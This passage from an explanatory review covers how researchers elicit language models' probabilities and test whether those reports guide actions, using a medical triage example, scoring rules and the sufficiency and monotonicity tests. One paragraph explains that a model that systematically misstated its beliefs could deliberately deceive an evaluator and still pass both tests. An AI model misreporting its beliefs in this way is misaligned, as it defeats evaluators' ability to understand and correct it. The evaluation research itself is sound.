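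A consistent misreading can also look like a stable attitude. The $10 bet had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount". If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet everything. If they include the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and it should bet nothing. Repeating the question 100 times would not show which reading a model had adopted.

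Buchanan and Foster's estimates add a different kind of support. For the seven open-weight models, they could read the internal scores that determine the chance of each answer. After correcting for option order, they found that their formula, which has a single measure of risk aversion, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in those scores. Each model's choices between pairs of portfolios also formed a consistent ranking in at least 95% of the sets of three tested, except Claude 4.5 Haiku's, at 86%.

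*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fitted prospect theory to the lottery choices of seven models. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, failed basic tests of fit. Estimates of loss aversion for the seven ranged from 0.01 to 4. The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". To match each phrase to a number, they offered a model the same prize with either a verbal or a numerical chance, and looked for the number at which it chose each equally often. Even with this matching, the models' choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed.

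This result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it appears. Changing "30%" to "unlikely" can change the model's belief about the odds, and the matching procedure only partly prevents this. A model that dislikes vague odds would choose the numerical option more often, so the procedure would assign the phrase too low a number. The fitted formula also has no separate term for noise, so differences in noise can distort the estimates of curvature and loss aversion. The researchers also told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, which rules out the method they might otherwise use.

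Both groups of studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. In Buchanan and Foster's data, Llama's internal scores follow the risk formula closely, but the differences between the scores are tiny. If one portfolio is better by the equivalent of five percentage points of return, Llama would pick it only about 55% of the time, while Gemma 4 would almost always pick it. Llama's scores therefore show a steady preference even though its choices look close to random. Wang, Lin and colleagues worked from choices, so noise of this kind would explain why prospect theory barely improved on guessing for Llama. It doesn't easily explain why the theory's predictions were off by 33 percentage points on average.

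Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, studied values instead of risk. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with the order swapped in half the trials. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should not choose that alternative over an improved version of the statement. In an average of 59.5% of sequences across 16 model configurations, the model's preference for the statement never fell as the versions improved. When models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

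A sequence of seven fails if it contains even one fall. If falls were spread evenly, a rate of about one in twelve steps would produce the 59.5%. Random sampling probably isn't the main cause, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and most choices between a given pair were nearly unanimous. But every improvement also changed the wording, so the test can't distinguish an unstable value from a reaction to particular words.

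A model can also score well on this measure by being indifferent to the improvements, since a flat sequence never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of sequences with a reliable upward trend, 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored only 25.3%, yet 86.1% of its sequences had such a trend. Letting the three GPT-5.4 models reason first raised their scores by 17 to 33 points, so part of their inconsistency comes from answering without reasoning. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

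Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how each group defines stability. A model can keep its place in a ranking while its answers shift with the wording. It can also prefer the better option in nearly every direct comparison and still fail a test that allows no reversals. The verbal probabilities and the ladder of statements also introduce new words, whereas Sun, Min and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues mostly repeated fixed prompts within each task.

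A stable ranking may be enough for a hospital choosing the more cautious of two models. But to predict one model's referrals, the hospital needs the referral rate itself to stay the same across rewordings of the prompt. It can check this only by rewording its own triage prompt and counting the referrals.

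## Asking a model for its probabilities

A real patient's file doesn't include the chance of disease, so an evaluator who wants to explain a model's referral has to find out what chance the model assigns. The table lists five common methods.

| Method | Example for the triage patient | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What is the probability that this patient has the disease?" | The stated number matches the belief | One short answer, usually repeated |
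| Verbal scale | A choice of labels from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" | The model and the evaluator mean the same thing by each label | One short answer, plus a way to turn labels into numbers |
| Token probability | The probability that the model's next word is "yes" when asked if the patient is ill | The chance of producing a word reflects the chance that it is true | One call, but with access to internal scores that many companies withhold |
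| Repeated samples | The share of "yes" among 20 separate answers | Answers vary as much as the model is unsure | 20 calls |
| Bets | Gain 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if healthy | The model cares only about the average number of points | Several bets at different odds |

### Where each method goes wrong

A model's answer to a direct question about probability may reflect a habit of phrasing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Wording affects stronger models too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fixed and reworded the question about how likely each answer was to be correct. The reported probabilities moved by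 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% cut-off. A shift of that size could make a sensible referral near the hospital's 20% threshold look like a mistake, so averaging over several wordings is worthwhile.

Verbal scales avoid false precision, but the evaluator can't compare "fairly likely" with a 20% threshold without deciding what number it stands for. They can still help when a model's numbers bunch together. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time on one test, while its choices from ten verbal labels still varied enough to analyse.

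A token is a word or part of a word, and its probability depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five small open models and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Coming from inside the model does not make either number the model's belief. If a model reasons first, its reasoning may also settle the answer, so the final word is almost certain even if the answer was very uncertain earlier.

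Another version asks the model for a number and reads the probabilities of its digits. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model continues from "0." and each possible next digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so 0 stands for 5% and 1 for 15%. If the model gives 0 a 60% chance and 1 a 40% chance, its estimate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. This method captures uncertainty between two numbers, but it can't produce an estimate below 5% or above 95%.

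Repeated sampling can fail to reveal the probability a model assigns. If asked for the likelier diagnosis, a model that puts the patient's chance of disease at 8% should answer "no" every time, and so should a model that puts it at 45%. The share of "yes" answers would give an estimate of 0% for both. Repetition also doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. In Meyer and colleagues' study, three extra samples all agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

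Bets are real choices, but those choices depend on the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. The bet in the table is worth taking above a 20% chance of illness, and the evaluator can vary the gain to see where the model switches. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as bets, as error costs and as a probability threshold to apply. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, possibly because of risk aversion. The strongest models showed little difference. Asking for fair odds instead of offering a bet can cause a misreading. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1 to 1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the question was shorter.

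### How the methods rank

Researchers usually judge these methods by how well they separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares results from three 2026 studies. Kumaran's row covers four models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

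| Study | Stated number | Token probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | not tested | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | not tested | 0.790 |
| Kumaran | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 | not tested |
| Kim and Kang, after the bare question | 0.702 | 0.568 | not tested |
| Kim and Kang, after the original prompt | 0.702 | 0.757 | not tested |

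Meyer and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated did better than agreement among samples, but they used only 99 questions, and each model made fewer than ten errors. Whether stated probabilities also do better than token probabilities depends on the prompt. Kumaran measured token probabilities when the model chose its answer, which is also where Kim and Kang found that token probabilities did best.

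These rankings reward accuracy, but an evaluator diagnosing an odd choice needs to know what the model believes, even if the belief is wrong. If a model refers a healthy patient because it puts the chance of disease at 40%, the evaluator wants it to report 40%. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model is misreporting its beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions and found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 40 for GPT-5.2. Those models may have accurately reported beliefs that were wrong.

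Smolin and Wilder used a more relevant measure. They asked each model 16 questions about the same case, inferred a belief from all the answers but one, and used it to predict the remaining answer. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. For weak models it had much less, so they need to be asked several questions.

Kumaran's results add a complication. The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or withdraw it better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses readiness to commit. If so, it already contains some of the preference that the evaluator is trying to separate from belief. (A mistaken belief could have a similar effect, because it would influence both the report and the later decision.)

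### Paying for honest reports

Economists often pay people for accurate reports, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a person believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports a probability *r*. If they receive *r* dollars when it happens and 1 − *r* dollars when it doesn't, an honest report earns 68 cents on average, but a report of 100% earns 80 cents.

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best average score. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which dates from a 1950 paper by Brier. With a maximum payment of $1, it pays:

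- 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens
- 1 − *r*² if it doesn't

For a person whose belief is *q*, the average payment is

*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*) × [1 − *r*²] = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *q*. A person who believes 80% earns an average of 84 cents by saying 80%, 83 cents by saying 70% and 80 cents by saying 60%.

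This works for someone who cares only about the average payment. A risk-averse person will also want to narrow the gap between the two possible payments. A report of 80% pays 96 cents or 36 cents, and a report of 74% pays about 93 cents or 45 cents. If the person's utility is the square root of money, the best report maximises

0.8 × √[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.2 × √[1 − *r*²]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

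0.8 × (1 − *r*) ÷ √[1 − (1 − *r*)²] = 0.2 × *r* ÷ √[1 − *r*²]

which holds at *r* = 0.737. The person does best by reporting about 74%, and an evaluator who took this at face value would mistake caution for a lower belief. By symmetry, a belief of 20% becomes a report of about 26%. Only a belief of 50% is safe, because reporting it already guarantees 75 cents.

### Three remedies

The first is to pay in lottery tickets. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) uses the quadratic formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money. A report of 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Because the only possible outcomes are prize or no prize, the curvature of utility doesn't affect which report is best. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report honestly.

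In Hossain and Okui's experiment, people's reports were closer to the known probabilities under this *binarized* rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result when each participant faced only one of the rules. In an earlier experiment, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found that lottery payments didn't make people risk-neutral and were worse at doing so than money.

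Another remedy keeps the quadratic rule and corrects the reports afterwards, and Hossain and Okui point to two versions of it. Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) also collect reports about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 74% for an event with a known 80% chance, the researcher can read the same person's 74% report about an event of unknown probability as a belief of 80%. Tsakas notes that this approach corrects for probability weighting as well as risk aversion. Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström (2010) instead estimate a person's risk attitude and belief together. Both corrections assume that people treat events with known and unknown probabilities alike.

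The last remedy is to find a *matching probability*. The evaluator offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance, then varies the known chance until the person is indifferent. Because the prize is the same in both options, its utility cancels out. Probability weighting also cancels out if the person weights known and unknown chances in the same way.

An experimenter can give people an incentive to state their match honestly by drawing a known chance at random. The person plays a lottery with that chance of winning if it is higher than their stated match, and otherwise bets on the event. This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with chances instead of prices, so people may misunderstand it in the same way. An evaluator testing a language model can instead offer each of a list of known chances in a separate conversation and see where the model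 switches from the event to the lottery.

### When explaining the incentive backfires

A rule that rewards honesty in theory can still discourage it in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on chances that participants already knew. The experimenter picked a red or a blue urn at random, told participants the chance that it was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and asked them to report that chance for a possible $8 prize. Everyone was told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw, for each possible report, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue, and one group got a calculator that combined these into an overall chance of winning.

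| Information about the incentive | False reports, all known chances | False reports, known chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full numerical details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numerical details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Giving participants full details nearly doubled the rate of false reports, mostly by drawing people towards 50%. For someone told 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, which may look like a good trade. Some participants said they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Risk aversion, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

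The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the numerical details, as in the original study, but the gap disappeared when they did. The binarized rule may still be better than the quadratic one, but these results suggest telling people that honest answers are in their interest without showing them the numbers.

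### Matched bets and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion lowers matching probabilities because the model is comparing a bet with an unknown chance to one with a known chance. The evaluator can detect this by also finding the matching probability for a bet that the event won't happen.

Suppose a model values getting 10 points if a patient is ill the same as a 40% chance of 10 points, and values getting 10 points if the patient is healthy the same as that 40% chance too. Read as beliefs, the two figures add up to only 80%, although the patient must be either ill or healthy. Both figures would make sense if the model believed each outcome was 50% likely and disliked unknown odds enough to lower each figure by ten percentage points. If it believed illness was 40% likely and had no such dislike, the figures would have been 40% for illness and 60% for health.

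If the dislike takes the same number of points off both matches, then

belief = ½ × (match for the event + 1 − match against it)

The calculation assumes that the dislike lowers both matches by the same number of points, and this assumption matters more when the matches are unequal. Matches of 10% for illness and 70% for health then give a 20% belief in illness, exactly at the hospital's threshold. If the dislike instead shrinks both matches by the same proportion, the belief is 10 ÷ (10 + 70), or 12.5%, which is below the threshold, so the patient should stay at home. Noise can also push the total away from 100%, so the evaluator should repeat both bets.

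Two matches that add up to 100% may still not reflect an honest belief, because a personal stake in the event, like that of the paralysed man's wife, can raise one and lower the other.

Daniel Ellsberg described this aversion to unknown odds in 1961. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, looked for it in the investments of 154 people. One of three outcomes had a known chance of 1/3, while the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose someone puts more money on the known outcome than on the cheaper of the two unknown ones, and does so again after the unknown outcomes swap prices. To explain both choices, a single set of probabilities would have to put each unknown outcome below 1/3, which is impossible because they total 2/3. On average, people showed mild ambiguity aversion, but they differed widely. A model with ambiguity aversion better explained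 the choices of 43% of people, and a model with fixed probabilities better explained those of 45%.

### A score that nobody pays

Telling a language model that a quadratic rule will score its answer may not motivate it, just as unpaid tokens may not motivate it in gambles. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities in four medical tasks, with and without a statement that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the statement changed the reported probabilities about as much as repeating the ordinary question did. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed considerably more.

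GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 didn't change their reports, perhaps because they were already reporting their beliefs or perhaps because they ignored the score. The wording affected Llama's reports, but this doesn't show that they became more honest. Models interpret a sentence about scoring as they do any other text, and it might prompt them to calculate a cautious answer, as Danz and colleagues' participants did. A plain question without payoffs avoids this risk.

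A score can change a model during training, when it determines which responses become more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Training with the quadratic rule cut the average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would give 0.204. Four other proper rules produced errors from 0.165 to 0.173, and the resulting models also differed in calibration, even though reporting the probability one believes gives the best expected score under all five. Such training can improve a model's forecasts, but it can't reveal what the model believed beforehand, because it may change the beliefs as well as the reports.

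### Why beliefs and actions need separate conversations

Asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. A language model that has just given a probability of 30% may choose an action to fit that number, and one that has just referred a patient may report a probability that justifies the referral. Either would make the model look more consistent than it is in normal use. The evaluator can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation, which isn't possible with a person.

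Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities when training them to make coherent decisions. Their belief question gave the evidence and the event, but no actions or payoffs, and they averaged five answers for each case. Leaving out the payoffs matters because a model told that a missed case carries a penalty of 4 might raise its stated probability as a precaution. The reported belief would then include the hospital's preferences, and the evaluator would count them twice.

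Separate conversations also have a drawback, because the model may reason differently in each and reach a different belief. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. If a reported probability does not match an action, the model may therefore have held a different belief in each conversation, rather than ignored the belief it reported.

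Averaging several reports gives a better estimate of the model's typical belief, but not of the belief behind one decision. To estimate that belief, the evaluator can let the model reason about the patient once, without asking for a number or an action, and then copy the conversation. The evaluator asks for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other, so both answers start from the same reasoning and neither can influence the other.

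## Testing whether reported beliefs guide the model's actions

Suppose an evaluator has a model's reported chance of disease and its referral decision for each of several hundred patients. The evaluator can check whether the reports are accurate by comparing them with the patients' outcomes, and whether the model acts on them by comparing them with the referrals. A model could report well-calibrated probabilities but refer patients by age alone, in which case its reports would not affect its referrals. Another model could give far too many patients a 40% chance of disease and refer everyone above 20%. Its reports would be wrong, but they would explain its referrals, and better medical knowledge would improve both.

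*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, gives the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may think questions burden the patient. Its reported confidence can separate these explanations only if the agent acts on that confidence. The paper proposes two tests of whether it does, called sufficiency and monotonicity.

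### The sufficiency test

Among patients for whom the model reports a 10% chance of disease, it refers some and not others because its choices are noisy. If 10% is the belief behind those choices, the model has no further information about which of these patients are ill, so the disease should be equally common among those it refers and those it doesn't. If instead 16% of the referred patients are ill and only 4% of the others, the model's choices must have drawn on something about the patients that its reports left out. A report is *sufficient* if, once we know it, the action gives us no further information about the true outcome.

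The report doesn't have to be accurate. If 30% of both groups are ill, the figure of 10% is badly wrong but still sufficient.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's preferences either, because an unusual attitude to risk can't explain a failure. A model that strongly dislikes missed cases will refer more of the patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of being ill, but it can't pick out which of them are ill. The same is true of a model that distorts probabilities or is averse to losses, as Yamin and colleagues prove for prospect theory.

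The test assumes that an action's value depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model that disliked referring young people, regardless of whether they were ill, could fail the test because age is related to illness. Yamin and colleagues deliberately exclude such preferences. If preferences could vary with every detail of a case, a model might prefer whatever it did each time, and no behaviour could count as evidence against any report.

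### The monotonicity test

A model that reports random numbers and refers patients at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions contain no information about the patients. The evaluator therefore also checks that choices shift steadily as the reported probability rises. This check is simple when there are two options. If a model refers 10% of patients with low reported probabilities, 60% of those in the middle and 30% of those with high ones, no fixed preference can explain the pattern.

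With three options, one of them can reasonably become more popular and then less. Deferring a decision, for example, makes most sense in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues handle this by sorting patients into groups by reported probability and calculating an index for each group:

index = sum over all actions of (share of patients who get the action × extra worth of the action if the patient is ill)

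An action's extra worth is its utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. In this invented example, the extra worth is 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

| Reported chance of disease | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 |

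The index rises at each step, so the model passes. A real evaluator doesn't know the extra worths, so a computer searches for values, not all equal, that make the index rise at each step. The model fails only if no such values exist.

Because the test allows for unusual preferences, it would also pass a model that steadily referred fewer patients as its reported chance of disease rose. Such a model might want to miss people who are ill. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's doctor, only an assumption about what a decision-maker is likely to want can rule out that preference.

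### What a pass leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, an evaluator can learn nothing from the reports, actions and outcomes in a single task beyond what the two tests show. If a model passes both, we can construct an imaginary decision-maker who really holds the reported beliefs, chooses roughly rationally and produces exactly the same pattern of data, so no further analysis of those data could tell the two apart.

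A model that misreports its beliefs can also produce the same data. Suppose it refers patients when it believes their chance of disease is above 20%, but halves every probability before reporting it. The evaluator then sees it refer patients whose reported chance is above 10%. Halving loses no information and keeps the patients in the same order, so the reports pass both tests. The evaluator would conclude that the model treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless referral, when the true figure is four. Outcomes might show that the reports are too low, but not whether the model is misreporting its beliefs or is honestly mistaken. A sufficiently capable model could therefore deliberately deceive an evaluator and still pass both tests.

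### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. The tasks were to judge whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models gave the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred.

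Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairings of model and task. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the true outcome from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error, and in how many tasks each model passed the monotonicity test. A strict pass means the index reliably rose at every step, while a weak pass means it may have stayed flat.

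| Model | Average reduction in error | Strict passes | Weak passes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The reduction in error was not reliably above zero in half of the 16 pairings. It was reliable for every model on heart disease and largest for Llama on diabetes, at about 30%. Llama's results for crying infants show how much the tests differ, because they had the clearest monotonic pattern of all 16 pairings but also the strongest statistical link between action and outcome after allowing for the report.

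Small failures of sufficiency can occur even when a model acts on its beliefs. A model that puts one patient at 8% and another at 12% may report 10% for both and refer only the patient at 12%. Its belief may also differ between the two conversations, so the report is a noisy measure of the belief behind the action. Recalibrating the reports to match real frequencies didn't remove the failures, which is unsurprising because recalibration can't restore information that the reports left out.

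Models' internal activity also suggests that they can hold more information than they report. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained simple formulas to predict the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than the models' own reports, and acting on them optimally would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. However, such a formula can find information that the model doesn't use. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards a particular belief, the models' actions changed only slightly.

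Reasoning may help a model act on the beliefs it already has. In maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with the belief the researchers read from its internal activity, although that belief became less precise.

### One hidden belief behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case to test whether a single hidden belief could account for all of a model's answers. They covered nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Of those 13, one stated no stakes, four gave a probability threshold, four gave a pair of error costs, and four offered a bet.

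Their statistical model gives each case a hidden belief between 0 and 1. The reported probability scatters around this belief, and the belief also sets the chance that the language model will act:

odds of acting = (odds of the event ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

Each decision question has its own threshold and its own β. The threshold is the belief at which the language model acts half the time, and β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes there. Suppose the threshold is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and β is 2. A belief of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which is 4/9 of the threshold odds, so the odds of acting are (4/9)² and the model acts 16% of the time. At a belief of 40%, it acts 88% of the time.

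Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some cases and then tested them on new ones. They inferred the hidden belief from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. For the best models, predictions remained accurate even for a type of decision or a subject area left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden quantity brought no detectable improvement.

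A model that is good at the task could give consistent answers about a case by working out each one from scratch, even if no common belief lay behind them. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning partly addresses this problem. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers about the same case that followed different reasoning, so they shared something beyond the facts of the case.

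A model can give contradictory answers based on a single belief if it applies different thresholds to different questions. Suppose the prompt sets a threshold of 20%, and the model refers patients when its belief is above 20% but accepts an equivalent bet only above 35%. If its belief about a patient is 25%, it makes the referral and refuses the bet. An observer who knows both thresholds can predict both answers from that belief. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of pattern in weaker models, whose answers to different questions varied together across cases while their thresholds strayed from the instructions. Such a model needs help applying the decision rule, and better medical knowledge wouldn't remove the conflict.

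Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test using the inferred belief instead of a single report. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and outcomes averaged below 5% in relative terms, so relying on one noisy report may explain part of the failure in the four medical tasks. But they inferred the belief partly from the decisions they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

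### Bets that contradict stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked whether the models understood the task by offering bets on a fair coin at prices that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Six models always bet on the right side, but Gemma 2, a small open model, chose the wrong side in two of four bets.

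The researchers then told the models to bet in line with their beliefs on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model chose the side favoured by its own reported probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Random choice doesn't explain this, because the models mostly bet on the same side when the researchers changed the goal from maximizing average winnings to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth.

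The betting prompt included the market's probability, which the belief question did not, and a model could reasonably move its belief towards that number. Suppose it believes an event is 70% likely and the market's probability is 60%. Under the logarithmic goal, it should stake 25% of its money on the event. If it lowers its belief to 65% after seeing the market's probability, it should stake 12.5%. Smaller bets than expected are therefore weak evidence that the model's bets are inconsistent with its reported beliefs. But moving part of the way towards the market's probability never changes which side is the better bet, so bets on the wrong side need another explanation, such as a belief that fluctuates around the market's probability or a failure to apply the betting rule.

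Two other tests gave milder results. In one, Pal and colleagues let the models look up answers to trivia questions if they were unsure. In the other, they told the models that their answers were wrong. When their confidence was higher, models generally searched less and stood by their answers more, but the relationship was only moderate and in some cases absent. Calibration only weakly predicted how closely a model's actions matched its confidence (an average correlation of 0.17), although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Pal and colleagues think the likely causes are that the methods of asking don't fully capture the belief that matters and that models may not have a fixed belief to capture.

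A model can also appear to ignore its confidence because it ignores the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a scoring scheme that gave 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On a very hard exam, all ten would have scored higher by answering only when their stated confidence justified the risk.

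That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had useful confidence estimates but neglected them. All ten scores still averaged below zero at high penalties, so declining every question would have scored higher. If a model nearly always answers, its decisions vary too little to show whether its confidence guides them, and it may be giving the penalty almost no weight.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

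In Kumaran's study, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later withdraw an answer than of whether the answer was right. The average gap across eight models was 0.16 in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

A mistaken belief could also produce this gap. Kumaran tried to rule out a simple version of this explanation, in which stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. For the four models that didn't reason first, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawals (median 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

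This is good evidence against random noise in an otherwise accurate estimate, but a systematic mistake would produce the same result. A model that overrates familiar-sounding answers would report high confidence in them and not withdraw them, so the error would predict its decisions but not whether its answers were correct. In Gemma 4, internal activity recorded just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned withdrawal, predicted later withdrawals very well (0.94) and correctness only modestly (0.66). That activity could represent a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer.

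### How far the findings conflict

The clearest disagreement is between Pal and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder. Differences between the models probably explain some of it, since the strongest results in the later study came from newer and more capable ones. The tests also use different standards. The Metaculus test counts a bet as consistent only if it falls on the correct side of a particular price, whereas Smolin and Wilder let each type of question have its own threshold. A model whose actions follow its beliefs, but at the wrong thresholds, would therefore do badly on the bets and well on the predictions. The milder results for searching and standing by answers fit this explanation, because those tests required only that behaviour change with confidence.

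Kumaran's results agree with Smolin and Wilder's that reports predict actions, but raise doubt about whether the reported number is purely a belief or already includes a preference about when to commit. Neither the sufficiency test nor the monotonicity test can distinguish these possibilities, because a model that raised its reported probabilities out of caution could still pass both.

An evaluator can test whether a model's reported probability is separate from its preferences by changing the penalty for a mistake. The chance that a patient is ill doesn't depend on the penalty for missing the disease, but the model's readiness to refer the patient should. The evaluator can set this penalty at 1, 4 and 20 in different prompts, and ask separately for the probability and the referral decision under each. If the reported probability rises with the penalty, it contains some of the preference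 that the evaluator wants to measure separately. If only the referral rate rises, the penalty isn't affecting the reported probability, which is how a belief should behave. The test works only if the model responds to penalties. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed their stated confidence as the penalty grew, but they hardly changed their decisions either, so their steady confidence doesn't show whether their reports were free of preference.

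## Splitting a bad decision into belief error and payoff error

Comparing a model's reports with its actions can show that the two disagree, but not how much the disagreement raises the expected penalty. An evaluator can calculate this if they know the true probability and have stated the penalties. Nobody knows a real patient's true probability of disease, for example, so the evaluator usually has to build an artificial task.

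Sun, Wang and colleagues measure the damage as *regret*, the expected loss from the action the model took minus the expected loss from the best available action. They divide regret into two parts, using the true probability to calculate every expected loss:

- belief loss = loss from the action that the reported probability implies − loss from the best action
- remainder = loss from the action taken − loss from the action that the reported probability implies

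The two parts add up to the total regret.

### One patient, four results

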